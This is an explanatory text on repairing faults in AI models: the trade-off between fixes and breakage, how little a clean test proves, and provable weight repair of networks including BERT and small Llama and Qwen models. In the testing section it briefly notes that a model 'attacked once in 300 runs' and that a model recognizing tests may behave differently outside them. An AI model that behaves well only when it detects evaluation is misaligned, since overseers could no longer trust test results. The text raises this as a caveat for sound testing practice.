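Suppose the assistant fails in 2% of conversations and an edit fixes 60% of those failures. This raises the success rate by 0.02 × 0.60, or 1.2 percentage points. If the edit also breaks 1.5% of the other conversations, it lowers the success rate by 0.98 × 0.015, or about 1.5 points. The assistant is then slightly worse overall, even though the edit fixed most of its failures. To improve the assistant overall, the edit would have to break less than 1.22% of the other conversations. If the assistant failed in 10% of conversations, the same edit would gain 6 points and lose 1.35.

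The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If a wrong refund promise costs the shop three times as much as a typical new error, the gain counts as 3.6 points and the edit is worth making. The engineers should choose these weights when they write down the intended behaviour, because later they will be tempted to choose weights that favour the repair.

Breakage this small is easy to miss. An edit that breaks 1.5% of ordinary conversations has a 22% chance of breaking none in a test of 100, and about a 1% chance of breaking none in a test of 300.

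### How little a clean test shows

A repaired model that never fails in testing may still fail in use. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For 300 trials,

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.01$$

Even with no failures in 300 trials, the true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives this upper limit when none fail, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Claude Mythos 5.1 attacked once in 300 runs, which raises the limit to about 1.6%.

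But those 300 runs used only 100 different challenges, and repeated runs of the same challenge are not fully independent. Testing 300 rewordings of ten questions may likewise reveal little more than testing the original ten. The calculation also applies only to inputs like those in the test, and a model that recognizes tests may behave differently outside them. The shop therefore needs to test more familiar conversations as well as unfamiliar ones, including its phone transcripts.

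*Mind the Gaps* also tested unfamiliar wording by replacing the usual prompt with a terse list of requirements on a third of the tasks. ASTRA's average success rose from 64.7% to 70.9%, while the unrepaired models' success fell from 17.4% to 13.6%. The repairs clearly didn't depend on the original wording. But the list included the current interface's name and signature, and the models still had to write the same programs.

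The test for side effects was weaker. After each repair, the experimenters scored the model on 32 unrelated programming problems, and a measure of text overlap fell by 0.1% and 2.0% in the two larger models and by 4.1% in the smallest. But they used teacher forcing, which can hide errors that would build up in ordinary use. The repairs also targeted other problems from the same benchmark, not outdated interfaces.

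Later training can bring back a behaviour that a repair has only suppressed, so the engineers should rerun the saved tests after any further fine-tuning or editing. If they use the results to adjust the repair, they'll need new conversations for the next final test.

### Repairs that come with a proof

Testing can only sample inputs. Provable repair instead finds a weight change that guarantees certain outputs on every input in a stated set, which can contain infinitely many inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, explain their method with a tiny network. For x between 0 and 2, it computes

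$$y = -wx + \max(x-1,\,0), \qquad w = 1$$

The second term is a neuron that stays off until x reaches 1. The output therefore falls from 0 to −1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at −1. Suppose the specification requires y to lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The graph consists of straight lines, so it is enough to check the two ends of this range and the bend at x = 1. If w changes by Δ, the outputs at these points are

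$$y(0.5) = -0.5 - 0.5\Delta, \qquad y(1) = -1 - \Delta, \qquad y(1.5) = -1 - 1.5\Delta$$

The first output must be at most −0.4, so Δ can't be below −0.2. The second must be at least −0.8, so Δ can't be above −0.2. Setting Δ to −0.2 satisfies both and makes the third output −0.7, which is also in range. A larger network produces thousands of such inequalities. Standard linear programming software, which minimizes a quantity subject to linear inequalities, finds the smallest change that satisfies them all.

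This works only if the bends don't move. Doubling the weight on x inside the second term would make it max(2x − 1, 0) and move the bend from 1 to 0.5. Sotoudeh and Thakur prevent this by giving the network two copies of its weights. The first copy stays fixed and determines which neurons are on. The second uses those on-off settings to compute the output. The repair changes one layer of the second copy, so the output changes in exact proportion to the weight change.

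The guarantee applies only to what the specification covers. In the tiny network, the repair also changes the output at x = 2 from −1 to −0.6. If −1 was correct, the repair has introduced an error even though it provably meets its specification.

The same problem arose in a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, which has 13,350 weights and five inputs. Finding all the bends was practical only for regions of one or two dimensions, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired ten flat slices of the five-dimensional input space. The repair took 21 seconds and guaranteed safe advice everywhere on the slices. Outside them, it left 290 of 5,466 known violations and introduced no errors at 5,466 other points where the advice had been right. Fine-tuning left fewer violations, 216, but introduced errors at 650 points.

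The method can also prove that a location is unsuitable. If the inequalities for a layer have no solution, no change to that layer alone in the two-copy network can satisfy the specification. This ruled out every layer but the last in the aircraft network, and two of the ten layers tested in an image classifier that had to classify 752 images correctly. Such a proof is stronger evidence about where a repair is possible than a failed experiment, but it doesn't show where the fault arose.

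Fine-tuning with good settings did better than the provable repair in a test on handwritten digits obscured by fog. The provable repair guaranteed the right answer on 100 training digits at every fog level up to a set maximum. On other foggy digits, it raised accuracy by 42.9 or 46.0 percentage points, depending on the layer, and it lowered accuracy on clear digits by 2.4 or 5.9 points. Fine-tuning with good settings raised accuracy on foggy digits by 60.0 points and lowered it on clear digits by 3.2, but without a guarantee. With poor settings, the gain was 37.7 points and the loss was 31.4.

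### How far provable repair has scaled

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for a second copy of the weights. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) extended guarantees for listed images to transformers that classify images. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (2025) contrasts this approach with repairs based on fault localization, after which the model may still violate the specification.

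Larger regions required a method that didn't have to find every bend. In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (2024), Tao and Thakur computed upper and lower limits on each layer's output as the weights vary, and required the final limits to lie within the allowed range. Their method solved all 423 single-property problems from a network verification competition, each within 45 seconds. They couldn't check how the edits affected the networks' accuracy, because the competition provides no data for that.

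They also repaired a 12-layer version of BERT that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. The guarantee covered 66 sentences, with changes of up to 0.0001 in each input number. It had already held for at least 60 of those sentences before the repair. The repair took 16 minutes and lowered general accuracy from 84.07% to 83.52%.

*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repaired BERT and a smaller version of it on sentences altered slightly to fool a classifier. The method changes one layer just before the output, using constraints on each listed sentence. It fixed every sentence in four repair sets of 47 to 108 sentences each, and the models' answers to 200 or 800 protected examples all stayed right. On other ordinary examples, accuracy fell from 98–99% to between 83.8% and 92.7%. On new altered sentences, accuracy reached only 44.1% to 69.0%.

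This guarantee can come with lower accuracy on ordinary sentences, and the net-benefit formula shows when the trade is worthwhile. With BERT classifying reviews, the repair raised accuracy on new altered sentences by 41.5 points and lowered it on ordinary ones by 5.8. It therefore improved overall accuracy only if altered sentences made up more than about 12% of use. LoRA training on the same layer gained 36.8 points and lost 0.5, so its threshold was about 1.3%. LoRA was the better choice unless altered sentences made up more than half of use. But it fixed only 91.9% of the listed sentences, which would not be enough for someone who needed all of them to be right.

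Some edits to larger language models come with guarantees, but not about the models' answers. In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Tao and Thakur edited a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion. They guaranteed the models' attributions, which are scores for how much each token influenced the answer. On 100 or 200 sentences that each model had misclassified, they made its attributions closely match those of a larger model that had answered correctly. This took 9 to 32 minutes. On separate sentences, Qwen's accuracy rose from 85.9% to about 88%, but Llama's stayed near 60%, so correcting the attributions on the chosen sentences did little for Llama's other answers.

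ASTRA solves similar equations in models with up to 9 billion weights, but its solutions are approximate and don't guarantee what the model will write. *RepTran* (2026), which searches for repairs to transformers, leaves open whether its approach would remain effective and fast enough for models with billions of weights.

A guarantee also requires a formal specification, which more computing power wouldn't provide. Tao and Thakur acknowledge that safety may be difficult or impossible to define formally for a chatbot. To get a guarantee for its assistant, the shop would need a mathematical description of every conversation in which a customer gets the return period wrong, and another of every acceptable reply. It could list its 200 conversations instead, but the guarantee would cover only those.
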